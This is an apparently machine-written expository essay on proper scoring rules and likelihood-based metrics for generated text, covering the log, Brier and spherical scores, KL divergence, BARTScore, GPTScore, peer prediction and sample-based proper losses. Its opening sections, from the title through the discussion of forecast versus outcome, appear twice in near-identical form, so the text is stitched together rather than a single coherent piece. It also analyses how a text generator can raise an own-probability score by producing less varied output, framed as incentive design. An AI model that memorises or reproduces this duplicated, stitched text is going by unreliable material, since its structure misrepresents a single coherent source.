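# Properness of likelihood-based scores for evaluating generated text

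## Proper scoring rules and the probability of a text

A likelihood-based score judges a generated text by a log-probability from a language model, a program that assigns probabilities to texts, usually given some preceding text. The score can use the probability of the generated text itself, or the probability the model assigns to some other text given the generated text. Researchers use such scores to rank machine translations and summaries, to reward language models in training, and to pay people for written reviews that nobody can check against an answer key. In each case, a person or training procedure will eventually search for the texts that score highest, so the designer of the score needs to know which texts those are.

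In forecasting theory, a scoring rule is "proper" if forecasters cannot improve their expected score by reporting probabilities they don't believe. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) traces the idea to Glenn Brier, who looked for such a rule in 1950, and John McCarthy, who first stated the general condition clearly in 1956. Waghmare and Ziegel treat a score as a penalty to minimise, while others treat it as a reward to maximise. The numbers below follow the reward convention, so higher is better, and all logarithms are natural.

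### A forecast of rain

A scoring rule is a function that takes a probability forecast and the event that happened, and returns a number. It is proper if a forecaster maximizes her expected score, computed under her own belief, by stating that belief. It is strictly proper if every other forecast gives a lower expected score.

Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of rain tomorrow is 0.7. Her log score is the logarithm of the probability she assigned to what happened. If she says 0.7, she scores log 0.7 = -0.357 if it rains and log 0.3 = -1.204 if it stays dry, so her expected score under her own belief is -0.611. If she exaggerates and says 0.9, her score rises to -0.105 if it rains but drops to -2.303 if it stays dry, and her expected score falls to -0.765.

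The linear score, which is the probability a forecaster gave to the actual outcome, without a logarithm, rewards her for overstating her confidence. If she believes an event has probability 0.7 but states a probability p, her expected score is 0.7p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.4p. Stating 0.7 honestly gives an expected score of 0.58, while claiming certainty gives the maximum, 0.70.

Two other rules, both strictly proper, matter for language models. The Brier score, in the version used here, is twice the probability of what happened minus the sum of the squared probabilities of all possible outcomes. The spherical score is the probability of what happened divided by the length of the probability vector (the square root of that sum of squares). The expected scores for a belief of 0.7 are as follows.

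| Stated chance of rain | Log score | Brier score | Spherical score | Linear score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | -0.693 | 0.50 | 0.707 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 (honest) | -0.611 | 0.58 | 0.762 | 0.58 |
| 0.9 | -0.765 | 0.50 | 0.729 | 0.66 |
| 1.0 | minus infinity | 0.40 | 0.700 | 0.70 |

The linear score also fails when there are more than two outcomes. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, give the example of someone whose belief about a quantity is a standard normal distribution. Reporting that distribution gives an expected linear score of about 0.28, while reporting a very narrow uniform distribution around zero gives close to 0.40. In general, the linear score rewards people for concentrating probability on whatever they think is most likely.

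Multiplying a proper scoring rule by a positive constant, or adding a quantity that depends only on the outcome, leaves it proper because the forecaster cannot influence either. Forecasters often report a "skill score", which divides the gain over a reference forecast by the gain that a perfect forecast would have made. Gneiting and Raftery point out that this ratio is generally improper even when the underlying rule is proper. For the Brier skill score, Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that the benefit of reporting a forecast that differs from one's true belief shrinks towards zero as the number of independent forecasts grows, but it can still matter when there are only a few. Anyone who normalises a score should check again that it is proper.

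### Why the log score is strictly proper

The proof takes a few lines. Let P be the forecaster's belief and q the forecast that she states, both spread over a list of possible outcomes i. Under her own belief, honesty earns the sum of P(i) log P(i) on average, and stating q earns the sum of P(i) log q(i). The difference is what she loses by stating q:

Σ P(i) log P(i) − Σ P(i) log q(i) = Σ P(i) log [P(i) / q(i)]

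The right-hand side is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, of q from P. It remains to show that it is never negative. For any positive number t, log t is at most t − 1, and the two are equal only at t = 1. Put t = q(i)/P(i) for every outcome that P allows:

−KL = Σ P(i) log [q(i) / P(i)] ≤ Σ P(i) [q(i)/P(i) − 1] = Σ q(i) − Σ P(i) ≤ 0

The last step holds because P sums to one over those outcomes and q sums to at most one. Equality requires q(i) = P(i) everywhere, so any departure from the belief lowers the expected score, and the log score is strictly proper. In the rain example, the KL divergence of the 0.9 forecast is 0.154, the difference between the expected scores -0.611 and -0.765.

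The same algebra holds if P is the distribution that generates the outcomes rather than a belief. The true distribution then has the highest expected log score, and every other forecast scores lower in expectation by its KL divergence.

The bottom row of the table shows a drawback of the log score. A forecaster who gives probability zero to an event that then happens scores minus infinity, and her average stays at minus infinity however well she forecasts on other days. Critics have long objected to this, and to the score's sensitivity to small changes in very small probabilities.

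### Scoring only what happened

The log score depends only on the probability the forecast gave to the event that occurred. A scoring rule with this property is called local. The linear score is also local, but the Brier and spherical scores are not, because both require the sum of the squared probabilities of all possible outcomes.

A scoring rule is proper if honest reporting is optimal, and local if it depends only on the probability given to the outcome that occurred. With two outcomes, every rule is local, since one probability fixes the other. For three or more, José Bernardo proved in 1979 that, under some regularity conditions, the log score is the only rule that is both proper and local, up to a constant multiplier and an added function of the outcome.

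The log score uses only the probability of the observed sequence, which is close to a practical necessity for text. A vocabulary of 50,000 words and word-pieces yields about 10^94 different sequences of length twenty, too many to sum squared probabilities over, as the quadratic score requires.

One drawback of locality is that near misses get no credit. Bernardo thought it right that only the probability near the true value should count, but Gneiting and Raftery call this debatable and note that meteorologists have wanted rules that reward near misses. In text, a near miss is a paraphrase. If the observed text is "it rained yesterday", the log score gives a model no credit for having put most of its probability on "there was rain yesterday".

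### How a language model assigns a probability to a text

A language model does not store a probability for each text. It works through the text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the tokens before. The probability of the whole text is the product of the probabilities of the tokens that occurred:

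q(x given c) = q(x₁ given c) × q(x₂ given c, x₁) × … × q(xₙ given c, x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Here x is the text, x₁ to xₙ are its tokens, and c is whatever the model read first, such as a question or a document to summarise. Suppose that the tokens of "It rained yesterday", followed by the marker that ends the text, have probabilities 0.2, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. Their product is 0.003, and its natural logarithm, -5.81, is the sum of the logarithms of the four probabilities. The product must include the end marker, because without it the result is the probability that a text begins with those words, and those probabilities do not sum to one over all texts.

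A language model that assigns probabilities to texts is a forecaster, and developers score it as one. They set aside texts that the model has not seen in training, compute the log-probability it assigns to each, and average. The negative of that average is the held-out log-loss. For a model q and texts drawn from a true distribution P, its expected value is the entropy of P (how unpredictable the texts are to a forecaster who knows P exactly) plus the KL divergence of q from P. The entropy does not depend on q, so the expected loss is lowest only when q equals P, which makes held-out log-loss strictly proper for the model that supplies the probabilities.

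The result also holds for models that answer prompts. Waghmare and Ziegel show that, when forecasts depend on a context, a scoring rule is strictly proper exactly when a forecaster can get the best average score over contexts and outcomes only by giving the true conditional distribution for almost every context. An evaluation can therefore average scores over many prompts and doesn't need repeated outcomes for the same prompt.

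The texts have to be held out because properness assumes a forecast fixed before the outcome is known. A model that has memorised a document can assign it a probability near one even if it forecasts new documents poorly. Nobody knows the entropy of English, so a loss of 2.1 per token does not show how far a model is from the true distribution. Only the difference between two models' losses on the same texts has a clear meaning, as an estimate of the difference between their KL divergences from that distribution. Comparing losses on different texts confuses the model's skill with the difficulty of the text, since legal boilerplate, for example, is much easier to predict than poetry.

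For every rule in this family, strict properness guarantees only that the true distribution scores best, and no language model is the true distribution. Waghmare and Ziegel stress that different proper rules can rank two imperfect forecasters in opposite orders, even with unlimited data.

### Other proper rules for language models

Other strictly proper rules, such as the Brier and spherical scores, might serve language models as well as the log score or better, but they require a sum over all possible texts. Shao, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, avoid this sum by applying the rule at each token instead of to the whole text. Each sum then covers only the tokens in the vocabulary, and the model has already computed a probability for each, so the scores take little extra computation. They also prove that this method stays strictly proper.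 The expected total is a sum of expected token scores, one for each possible beginning of a text. Each expected score is highest only when the model's next-token probabilities match the true ones, and if all of those match, so does the probability of the whole text.

They then changed only the training loss. Among models trained from scratch on English–German translation, English–French translation and news summarisation, those using the log score learned fastest and performed best at the end on all three tasks, followed by those using the spherical score and then the Brier score. They also took translation models already trained with the log score and finished the training with another rule, keeping the total number of steps the same. On English–German, the BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, rose from 27.61 to 28.01 with Brier and 28.07 with spherical. On English–French,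 it rose from 41.92 to 42.50 with Brier, while the spherical gain, to 42.09, was not statistically significant.

The effect was larger when they tuned LLaMA-7B, a seven-billion-parameter language model, to follow instructions. Its English–German BLEU was 25.42 with the log score and 29.15 with the Brier score. For the 13-billion-parameter version, the difference was much smaller, 29.35 against 29.54, though some other language pairs gained more. On open-ended questions, the models tuned with the alternative rules did better overall, especially at extraction and reasoning, but the log-score model was better at writing, roleplay and science questions.

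During a fine-tuning run, the Brier and spherical scores on the English–German test set improved along with BLEU, while the log score worsened markedly. All three scoring rules have the same optimum, but a model some distance from it can improve on one rule while getting worse on another. BLEU measures the translations that a search procedure extracts from the model, and these can improve even as the model's probabilities as a whole become worse forecasts.

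Shao and colleagues also show that a strictly proper score can give only a weak incentive for honesty. Suppose there are 100 possible tokens, and the target distribution puts 0.901 on one of them and 0.001 on each of the rest. A forecaster who ignores the small probabilities and claims certainty has an expected log score of minus infinity, compared with -0.778 for the honest forecast. The certain forecast gets 0.802 against the honest forecast's 0.812 under the Brier score, and 0.9010 against 0.9011 under the spherical score. The honest forecast scores higher in all three cases, but the spherical difference is so small that it may have no effect on training. Shao and colleagues had to add a logarithmic term for the neglected tokens to restore the incentive. A designer should therefore check how large the penalty for a dishonest forecast is, as well as whether there is one.

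### Which part is the forecast, and which the outcome?

All the results so far concern whoever supplies the probabilities, but a score for generated text usually evaluates a different model or person. The text being evaluated is the candidate, x, and the model or person that wrote it is the generator. The scorer is the model whose probabilities make up the score, and its distribution is q. Many scores also use a reference, y, such as a human translation or a known answer, and a context, c. The first step in analyzing any such score is to identify the forecast, the outcome, and who controls each.

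An own-probability score is log q(x given c), the log-probability of the candidate itself. It has the same formula as held-out log-loss, and I suspect this similarity causes much of the misplaced confidence in the score.

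## Proper scoring rules and the probability of a text

A likelihood-based score judges a generated text by a log-probability that a language model computes. A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to texts, usually given the text before them. The score can use the probability of the generated text itself, or the probability of another text given the generated text. Researchers use such scores to rank machine translations and summaries, to reward language models in training, and to grade written reviews that have no answer key. In each case, a person or a training procedure will eventually search for the texts that score highest, so the designer of the score needs to know which texts those are.

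A rule for scoring probability forecasts is proper if forecasters cannot improve their expected score by reporting probabilities they don't believe. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace this idea to Glenn Brier, who looked for such a rule in 1950, and to John McCarthy, who first stated the general condition clearly in 1956. Waghmare and Ziegel treat a score as a penalty to minimise, while others treat it as a reward to maximise. The numbers below follow the reward convention, so higher is better, and all logarithms are natural.

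### A forecast of rain

A scoring rule assigns a number to a probability forecast and the event that then happened. It is proper if a forecaster maximizes her expected score, computed under her own belief, by reporting that belief. It is strictly proper if every other forecast gives her a lower expected score.

A forecaster believes that the chance of rain tomorrow is 0.7. Her log score is the logarithm of the probability she assigned to what happened. If she reports 0.7, she scores log 0.7 = -0.357 if it rains and log 0.3 = -1.204 if it stays dry, so her expected score under her belief is -0.611. If she exaggerates and reports 0.9, her score rises to -0.105 if it rains but falls to -2.303 if it stays dry, and her expected score under the same belief falls to -0.765.

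The linear score gives the forecaster the probability she assigned to the actual outcome, without taking its logarithm. If she believes an event has probability 0.7 but states a probability p, her expected score is 0.7p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.4p. Stating 0.7 gives her an expected score of 0.58, while claiming certainty gives her 0.70. The linear score is therefore not proper, because she maximizes her expected score by stating a probability she does not believe.

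Two other rules matter for language models. The Brier score, in one common version, is twice the probability assigned to the outcome that occurred, minus the sum of the squared probabilities of all possible outcomes. The spherical score divides the probability assigned to the outcome that occurred by the square root of that sum. Both are strictly proper. For a belief of 0.7, the expected scores are as follows.

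| Stated chance of rain | Log score | Brier score | Spherical score | Linear score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | -0.693 | 0.50 | 0.707 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 (honest) | -0.611 | 0.58 | 0.762 | 0.58 |
| 0.9 | -0.765 | 0.50 | 0.729 | 0.66 |
| 1.0 | minus infinity | 0.40 | 0.700 | 0.70 |

The linear score also fails when there are more than two outcomes. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) gives the example of someone whose belief about a quantity is a standard normal distribution. Reporting that distribution earns an expected linear score of about 0.28, while reporting a uniform distribution on a very narrow interval around zero earns close to 0.40. In general, the linear score rewards people for concentrating probability on the outcome they think most likely.

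Multiplying a proper scoring rule by a positive constant, or adding a quantity that depends only on the outcome, keeps it proper, because the forecaster cannot influence either. Forecasters often report a "skill score", which divides the gain over a reference forecast by the gain that a perfect forecast would have made. Gneiting and Raftery point out that this ratio is generally improper even when the underlying rule is proper. For the Brier skill score, Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that the benefit of reporting something other than one's true forecast shrinks towards zero as the number of independent forecasts grows, but it can still matter when there are only a few. Anyone who normalises a score should therefore check that it is still proper.

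### Why the log score is strictly proper

The proof takes a few lines. Let P be the forecaster's belief and q the forecast that she states, both spread over a list of possible outcomes i. Under her own belief, honesty earns the sum of P(i) log P(i) on average, and stating q earns the sum of P(i) log q(i). The difference is what she loses by stating q:

Σ P(i) log P(i) − Σ P(i) log q(i) = Σ P(i) log [P(i) / q(i)]

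The right-hand side is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, of q from P. It remains to show that it is never negative. For any positive number t, log t is at most t − 1, and the two are equal only at t = 1. Put t = q(i)/P(i) for every outcome that P allows:

−KL = Σ P(i) log [q(i) / P(i)] ≤ Σ P(i) [q(i)/P(i) − 1] = Σ q(i) − Σ P(i) ≤ 0

The last step holds because P sums to one over those outcomes and q sums to at most one. Equality requires q(i) = P(i) everywhere, so reporting any distribution other than the belief P lowers the expected score, and the log score is strictly proper. In the rain example, the KL divergence of the 0.9 forecast is 0.154, the difference between the expected scores of -0.611 and -0.765.

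The same algebra applies if P is the distribution that generates the outcomes rather than a belief. The true distribution then has the highest expected log score, and every other forecast's expected score is lower by its KL divergence from the true distribution.

As the bottom row of the table shows, a forecaster who gives an event zero probability gets a log score of minus infinity if it happens, and her average stays at minus infinity however good her other forecasts are. Critics have long objected to this and to the log score's sensitivity to small changes in the forecast.

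### Scoring only what happened

A scoring rule is local if the only part of the forecast it uses is the probability of the event that occurred. The log and linear scores are local, but the Brier and spherical scores are not, because they also require a sum over all possible outcomes.

A scoring rule is local if it depends only on the probability assigned to the outcome that occurred, and proper if honest reporting is optimal. With two outcomes, every rule is local, since one probability fixes the other. José Bernardo proved in 1979 that with three or more outcomes, under some regularity conditions, every rule that is both proper and local is the log score, up to a constant multiplier and an added function of the outcome.

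For text, the log score is close to a practical necessity because it requires only the probability of the observed sequence. The quadratic score also requires the sum of squared probabilities over all possible sequences. A vocabulary of 50,000 words and word-pieces yields about 10<sup>94</sup> sequences of length twenty, which is too many to sum over.

Bernardo thought it right that only the probability near the true value should count, but Gneiting and Raftery call this locality debatable and note that atmospheric scientists have proposed rules that give credit for near misses. Locality is a drawback for scoring text because a near miss may be a paraphrase. If the observed text is "it rained yesterday", the log score gives a model no credit for having put most of its probability on "there was rain yesterday".

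### How a language model assigns a probability to a text

A language model does not store a probability for each text. It works through the text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the tokens before. The probability of the whole text is the product of the probabilities of the tokens that occurred:

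q(x given c) = q(x₁ given c) × q(x₂ given c, x₁) × … × q(xₙ given c, x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Here x is the text, x₁ to xₙ are its tokens, and c is whatever the model read first, such as a question or a document to summarise. Suppose the tokens of "It rained yesterday" have probabilities 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3, and the marker that ends the text has probability 0.5. The product is 0.003, and its natural logarithm, -5.81, is the sum of the four tokens' logarithms. The product includes the end marker because without it the result would be the probability that a text begins with those words, and such probabilities do not sum to one over all texts.

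A language model is a probabilistic forecaster of the next text. To evaluate it, developers average the log-probabilities it assigns to texts it did not see in training. The negative of this average is the held-out log-loss. For a model q and texts drawn from a true distribution P, the expected loss is the entropy of P plus the KL divergence of q from P. The entropy measures how unpredictable the texts are even to a forecaster who knows P exactly. The model does not affect the entropy, so the expected loss is lowest only when q equals P. Held-out log-loss is therefore strictly proper for the model that supplies the probabilities.

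The result also holds for models that answer prompts. Waghmare and Ziegel show that, for forecasts that depend on a context, a scoring rule is strictly proper exactly when the best average score over contexts and outcomes goes only to a forecaster who has the true conditional distribution for almost every context. Averaging over many different prompts is therefore enough, without repeated outcomes for the same prompt.

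The texts have to be new to the model because properness assumes that the forecast is made before the outcome is known. A model that has memorised a document can assign it a probability near one, which reveals nothing about how it forecasts other documents. Nobody knows the entropy of English, so a loss of 2.1 per token does not show how far a model is from the true distribution. However, the difference between two models' losses on the same texts estimates the difference between their KL divergences. Losses on different texts are harder to compare because they depend on the difficulty of the text as well as the skill of the model, and legal boilerplate is much easier to predict than poetry.

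Under any strictly proper scoring rule, the true distribution has a better expected score than any other, but no language model is the true distribution. Waghmare and Ziegel stress that different proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently, even with unlimited data.

### Other proper rules for language models

The log score is only one of many strictly proper rules, and others might serve language models as well or better, but they are hard to apply because they require a sum over all possible texts. Shao, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, avoided this sum by applying the rule at each token instead of to the whole text. Each position has only as many possible outcomes as there are tokens in the vocabulary, and the model has already computed a probability for each. They proved that the loss remains strictly proper. The expected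 total is a sum of expected token scores, one for each possible beginning of a text. Each expected score is highest only when the model's next-token probabilities match the true ones, and if all of those match, so does their product, which is the probability of the whole text.

They then changed only the training loss. Models trained from scratch on English–German translation, English–French translation and news summarisation learned fastest and performed best with the log score, followed by the spherical score and then the Brier score. However, both alternatives improved English–German translation when used to fine-tune models partly trained with the log score, with the total number of training steps kept the same. The BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, rose from 27.61 to 28.01 with Brier and 28.07 with spherical. On English–French, it rose from 41.92 to 42.50 with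 Brier, but the spherical result, 42.09, was not significantly better than the baseline.

The effect was larger for LLaMA-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters, when it was tuned to follow instructions. Its English–German BLEU was 25.42 with the log score and 29.15 with the Brier score. For the 13-billion-parameter version, BLEU rose only from 29.35 with the log score to 29.54 with Brier, though some other language pairs gained more. On open-ended questions, the alternative rules did better overall, especially at extraction and reasoning, but the log score did better on writing, roleplay and science questions.

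During fine-tuning, the Brier and spherical scores on the English–German test set improved, as did BLEU, but the log score fell markedly. All three scoring rules have the same optimum, but a model some distance from it can improve on one score while getting worse on another. BLEU measures the translations that a search procedure extracts from the model, and these can improve while the model's probabilities become worse forecasts.

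Shao and colleagues also show that a strictly proper score may penalize a dishonest forecast only slightly. Suppose there are 100 possible tokens, and the target distribution puts 0.901 on one of them and 0.001 on each of the rest. Under the log score, a forecaster who claims certainty in the likeliest token has an expected score of minus infinity, while the honest forecast has -0.778. The expected scores are 0.802 and 0.812 under the Brier score, and 0.9010 and 0.9011 under the spherical score. This last difference is so small that it has almost no effect on training, so Shao and colleagues added a logarithmic term to strengthen the penalty for neglecting unlikely tokens. A designer should therefore consider the size of the penalty as well as whether there is one.

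### Which part is the forecast, and which the outcome?

Properness concerns whoever supplies the probabilities, but a score for generated text usually evaluates a different model or person, the generator, which wrote the text. The text being evaluated is the candidate, x. The scorer is the model whose probabilities make up the score, and its distribution is q. Many scores also use a reference, y, such as a human translation or a known answer, and a context, c. The first things to check about any such score are what serves as the forecast, what serves as the outcome, and who controls each.

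An own-probability score is log q(x given c), the log-probability that the scorer assigns to the candidate itself. It has the same formula as held-out log-loss, which probably explains some of the trust people place in it. But the scorer makes the forecast and the generator supplies the outcome, so the score is not proper for the generator, which is rewarded for producing text that fits the scorer's forecast.

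A reference-prediction score is log q(y | x, c), the log probability that the scorer q assigns to the reference y given x and the candidate c. The generator can influence this forecast through the candidate, but it does not control the reference. Such a score can be proper under conditions on the scorer and the reference.

Published metrics do not always keep the two apart. Yuan, Neubig and Liu (2021), in *BARTScore*, built theirs on BART, a model that reads one text and generates another. For a target text z and an input text u, the score is

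Σ wₜ log q(zₜ given u, z₁, …, zₜ₋₁)

with a weight wₜ on each token. They weighted all tokens equally, having found that ignoring common words or favouring rare ones did no better. *Toward Human-Like Evaluation for Natural Language Generation with Error Analysis* (2022) writes the same metric as an average per token, which amounts to setting every weight to one over the length.

In BARTScore, u and z can trade places. Yuan and colleagues compute it from source document to candidate (faithfulness), from reference to candidate (precision), from candidate to reference (recall), and as the mean of the last two. They present these as one metric in several directions and pick the direction to suit the human judgements: recall where annotators had counted how much of the reference a summary covers, and faithfulness where they had rated fluency or factual correctness. BARTScore agreed with human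 ratings better than earlier metrics did in 16 of 22 test settings, but the ratings were of existing texts that nobody had written to raise their BARTScore. Reversing the direction produces a different kind of score in terms of the incentives it creates.

*GPTScore* (Fu, Ng and colleagues, 2023) keeps the sum of weighted log-probabilities, again with equal weights, but changes the text on which the scorer conditions. That text is a template that combines a task description, a definition of the quality being tested, and the source or reference text. To grade fluency, for instance, the template includes an instruction to write a fluent and grammatical summary of the document, and the score is the log-probability of the candidate as a continuation. The same method can grade other qualities, such as factuality or depth. The candidate is always the outcome, so GPTScore is an own-probability score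 even when the template contains a reference.

Peer prediction methods reward people or models by how well their reports predict the reports of others, without using ground truth. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models*, apply this to written reviews. Their generative peer prediction mechanism rewards a review for how much it helps a language model predict another person's review of the same item. A variant rewards a review only for what it adds to a synopsis, such as a paper's abstract, so repeating the abstract earns little.

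Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use peer prediction to evaluate and train language models. Their algorithm grades two parties at once, the model being evaluated and the scorer, which they call the expert. The evaluated model gives an answer x and gets log q(y given x) − log q(y), where y is another model's answer. This difference measures how much x improves the forecast of y. The expert gets log q(y given x) + log q(y), the sum of the ordinary log scores for its two forecasts.

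Reference-answer rewards have the same form. In training, a model writes its reasoning about a question whose answer is known. The reward is the log-probability, or some other function of the probability, that a scorer assigns to the known answer given that reasoning.

| Score | Quantity | Outcome | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out log-loss, sign reversed | log q(text given context) | A text from the world | Judges the scorer itself |
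| BARTScore, source to candidate | log q(x given source) | Candidate | Own-probability |
| BARTScore, reference to candidate | log q(x given y) | Candidate | Own-probability |
| BARTScore, candidate to reference | log q(y given x) | Reference | Reference-prediction |
| BARTScore, both directions | Mean of the two rows above | Candidate and reference | Mixed |
| GPTScore | log q(x given instructions and source or reference) | Candidate | Own-probability |
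| Generative peer prediction | How well x predicts a peer's review, with or without a synopsis as baseline | Peer's review | Reference-prediction |
| Peer prediction between models | log q(y given x) − log q(y) | Another model's answer | Reference-prediction |
| Reference-answer reward | log q(y given question and x), or another function of that probability | Known answer | Reference-prediction |

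In every row, the forecast is the scorer's distribution. In some rows the generator writes the outcome, and in others it writes text that the scorer reads before forecasting the outcome.

### What "honest" can mean

A score is proper if honest reporting is optimal under it, but papers on text scores use "proper" and "truthful" in different senses.

In peer prediction, honesty means reporting one's own information. Lu and colleagues model a reviewer who examines an item and receives a private signal, which is a judgement of its quality. Truth-telling means reporting that signal. Qiu and colleagues give each participant a personal answer and classify any rule that turns it into a different answer as deceptive. A participant who sincerely reports a wrong answer is therefore honest in this sense. Qiu and colleagues' theorem covers this kind of honesty, but their training experiments measure accuracy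 against known answers. The theorem implies accuracy only to the extent that the models' own answers tend to be right.

Calibration is different from honest reporting of beliefs. Gneiting and Raftery define it as statistical consistency between forecasts and observations. For example, it should rain on about seven in ten of the days for which a forecaster gives a 0.7 probability of rain. A forecaster with a faulty barometer may state exactly what she believes and still be badly calibrated. Someone who announces the long-run frequency of rain every morning is calibrated by construction, but withholds everything she knows about that particular day. In generated text, calibration concerns whether claims qualified by phrases such as "probably" or "I am 90 per cent sure" are true as often as those phrases imply.

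An honest and calibrated respondent can still give a false answer. Lu and colleagues mention a well-known test question that asks whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. The capital is Harrisburg, but most people say yes, reasoning that Philadelphia is a big and famous city. They report their own belief faithfully, and a respondent who gives 60 per cent confidence to answers of this sort, and is right 60 per cent of the time, is also calibrated.

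A language model with the lowest possible held-out log-loss matches the frequency with which people write things. If most texts that answer a question name Philadelphia, the model that gives Philadelphia the higher probability gets the highest log score.

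## Scoring a text by its own probability

Suppose that a generator draws its texts from a distribution π and receives log q(x) for each text x, where q is the scorer's distribution. The context c stays fixed, so the formulas below omit it. The generator's expected score is the sum of π(x) log q(x) over all texts. Adding and subtracting the sum of π(x) log π(x) splits it into two parts:

Σ π(x) log q(x) = −H(π) − KL(π to q)

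H(π) is the generator's entropy, −Σ π(x) log π(x), which is higher when its texts are more varied. KL(π to q) is the KL divergence of q from π, which is zero only when the generator matches the scorer. The generator's score therefore improves when it matches the scorer more closely, but also when its text is less varied.

The generator maximizes its expected score by always producing the single text to which the scorer assigns the highest probability. The expected score is an average of log q(x) weighted by π(x), so it cannot exceed the largest value of log q(x). This is true of any scorer, including one whose distribution is exactly the true distribution P.

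Suppose people send one of three replies to a certain message, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the scorer assigns the replies exactly these probabilities.

| Generator's probabilities | Entropy | KL(π to q) | Own-probability score | Score after subtracting log π(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 (honest) | 1.030 | 0 | -1.030 | 0 |
| 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.802 | 0.085 | -0.887 | -0.085 |
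| 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 0.693 | -0.693 | -0.693 |

A generator that gives each reply as often as people do scores -1.030 on average, while one that always gives the most common reply scores -0.693. The linear score for forecasts fails in the same way, because its expected value is also linear in the probabilities that the forecaster controls.

### Paying the generator for variety

The simplest repair is to subtract log π(x), the log-probability the generator assigned to the text. The expected score is then −KL(π‖q), which reaches its maximum of zero only when π equals q. In the last column of the table, the honest generator has the highest score.

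The evaluator has to know π(x) to apply this correction. A developer can compute it for her own model, but nobody can compute it for a human writer or for a commercial model whose interface returns only text. Self-reported values don't work either, because a generator could raise its score by understating π(x).

A designer can also choose how much variety to pay for by adding β times the entropy to the expected score, for some positive weight β. The best π(x) is then proportional to q(x) to the power 1/β. To see why, let Z be the sum of q(x)^(1/β) over all texts, and let π* be the distribution q(x)^(1/β)/Z. Then

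Σ π(x) log q(x) + β H(π) = β log Z − β KL(π to π*)

The generator controls only the last term, which is zero when π equals π*. For the three replies, β = 1 leaves the probabilities at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Setting β to 0.5 squares the probabilities before rescaling them, which gives 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11, while β = 2 flattens them to 0.42, 0.32 and 0.26. As β approaches zero, the generator goes back to repeating the most common reply.

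Sampling from a language model at a "temperature" is similar. It raises each token's probability to the power of one over the temperature and rescales. But the rescaling happens at every token instead of once for the whole text, so the resulting distribution over texts is not quite the same.

Even with the right correction, the generator gets the best score merely by matching the scorer's distribution. Whether that is desirable depends on what that distribution represents.

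### Scoring a generator from samples alone

An evaluator who cannot read the generator's probabilities can still ask it for several texts. *Proper Losses for Discrete Generative Models* (Kimpara, Frongillo and Waggoner, 2023) shows which proper scores she can build from those texts.

The obvious penalty, the squared distance between the frequency of each text in a generated sample of n and its true probability, is not proper. Its expected value equals the squared distance between the generator's probabilities and the true ones, plus the variance of the observed frequencies, so the generator can reduce its penalty by being less random. Kimpara and colleagues give the example of a coin that lands heads with probability 0.1, for which the best imitation is always a coin with a lower probability of heads. By the formula, that lower probability is about 0.056 with ten tosses and zero with five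 or fewer.

Their remedy is to estimate the variance from the same samples and subtract it. The evaluator needs at least two texts from the generator to do this. She doesn't even need to know the true distribution, because samples from it will do. In the cheapest version, she takes two texts from the generator, x and x′, and one text y from the true distribution. The generator gets one point for each of its texts that equals y, and loses a point if its own two texts are equal. On average it earns

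2 Σ π(x) P(x) − Σ π(x)²

which is the Brier score from the rain example, averaged over true outcomes. For the three replies, honest sampling earns 0.38. Always sending the commonest reply earns zero, because the generator matches y half of the time with both of its texts but always loses the point for repeating itself.

Kimpara and colleagues also prove a limit on this method, which leads to two impossibility results. Any score that the evaluator computes from n independent texts has an expected value that is a polynomial of degree at most n in the generator's probabilities. This is because the probability of drawing a particular set of n texts is a product of n probabilities, and the expected score is a weighted sum of such products.

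The expected score of a single text is linear in the generator's distribution π, so the score cannot be strictly proper. This applies to log q(x) and to any other score computed from one text and some reference samples. The score log q(x) − log π(x) can be strictly proper only because it also uses the probability that the generator assigns to the text.

The other result is that when the generator is treated as the forecaster, no fixed number of samples can give an unbiased estimate of the expected log score. This is because the expected score is Σ P(x) log π(x), and a logarithm is not a polynomial.

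Kimpara and colleagues get round this by making the number of samples random. The evaluator draws that number from a Poisson distribution with mean α, a distribution with no upper limit, and this lets her estimate an infinite series instead of a polynomial. The series she needs is

−log π(x) = (1 − π(x)) + (1 − π(x))²/2 + (1 − π(x))³/3 + …

Let T be the number of texts she draws that differ from x. T also follows a Poisson distribution, with mean α(1 − π(x)). The expected value of T(T − 1)…(T − k + 1) is therefore αᵏ(1 − π(x))ᵏ, so dividing the product by αᵏ gives an unbiased estimate of (1 − π(x))ᵏ. All terms with k above T are zero, so the sum is finite. For example, if α is 2 and she draws two texts that differ from x, her estimate of −log π(x) is 2/2 + ½ × (2 × 1)/4 = 1.25. Averaging such estimates over texts x from the true distribution gives the generator's expected log-loss without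 reading any probabilities from the generator.

These scores are hard to use on long texts because they depend on exact matches. Two good translations of a long sentence rarely agree word for word, so the evaluator would almost always record zero matches, whether or not the generator was honest. In a test with K = 10,000 possible outcomes, Kimpara and colleagues' estimates averaged within about ten per cent of the true value once the number of samples passed K log K, or about 92,000. A twenty-token text has far more than 10,000 possible values. The method suits short answers, or texts sorted into a few categories, better than free prose.

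### The two directions of KL divergence

Held-out log-loss and the corrected own-probability score both contain a KL divergence, but in opposite directions. Training a model q on human text minimises KL(P to q), which averages over texts that people write. Optimising the corrected score minimises KL(π to q), which averages over texts that the generator writes. Each divergence is zero only when its two distributions match, but they penalise different mistakes.

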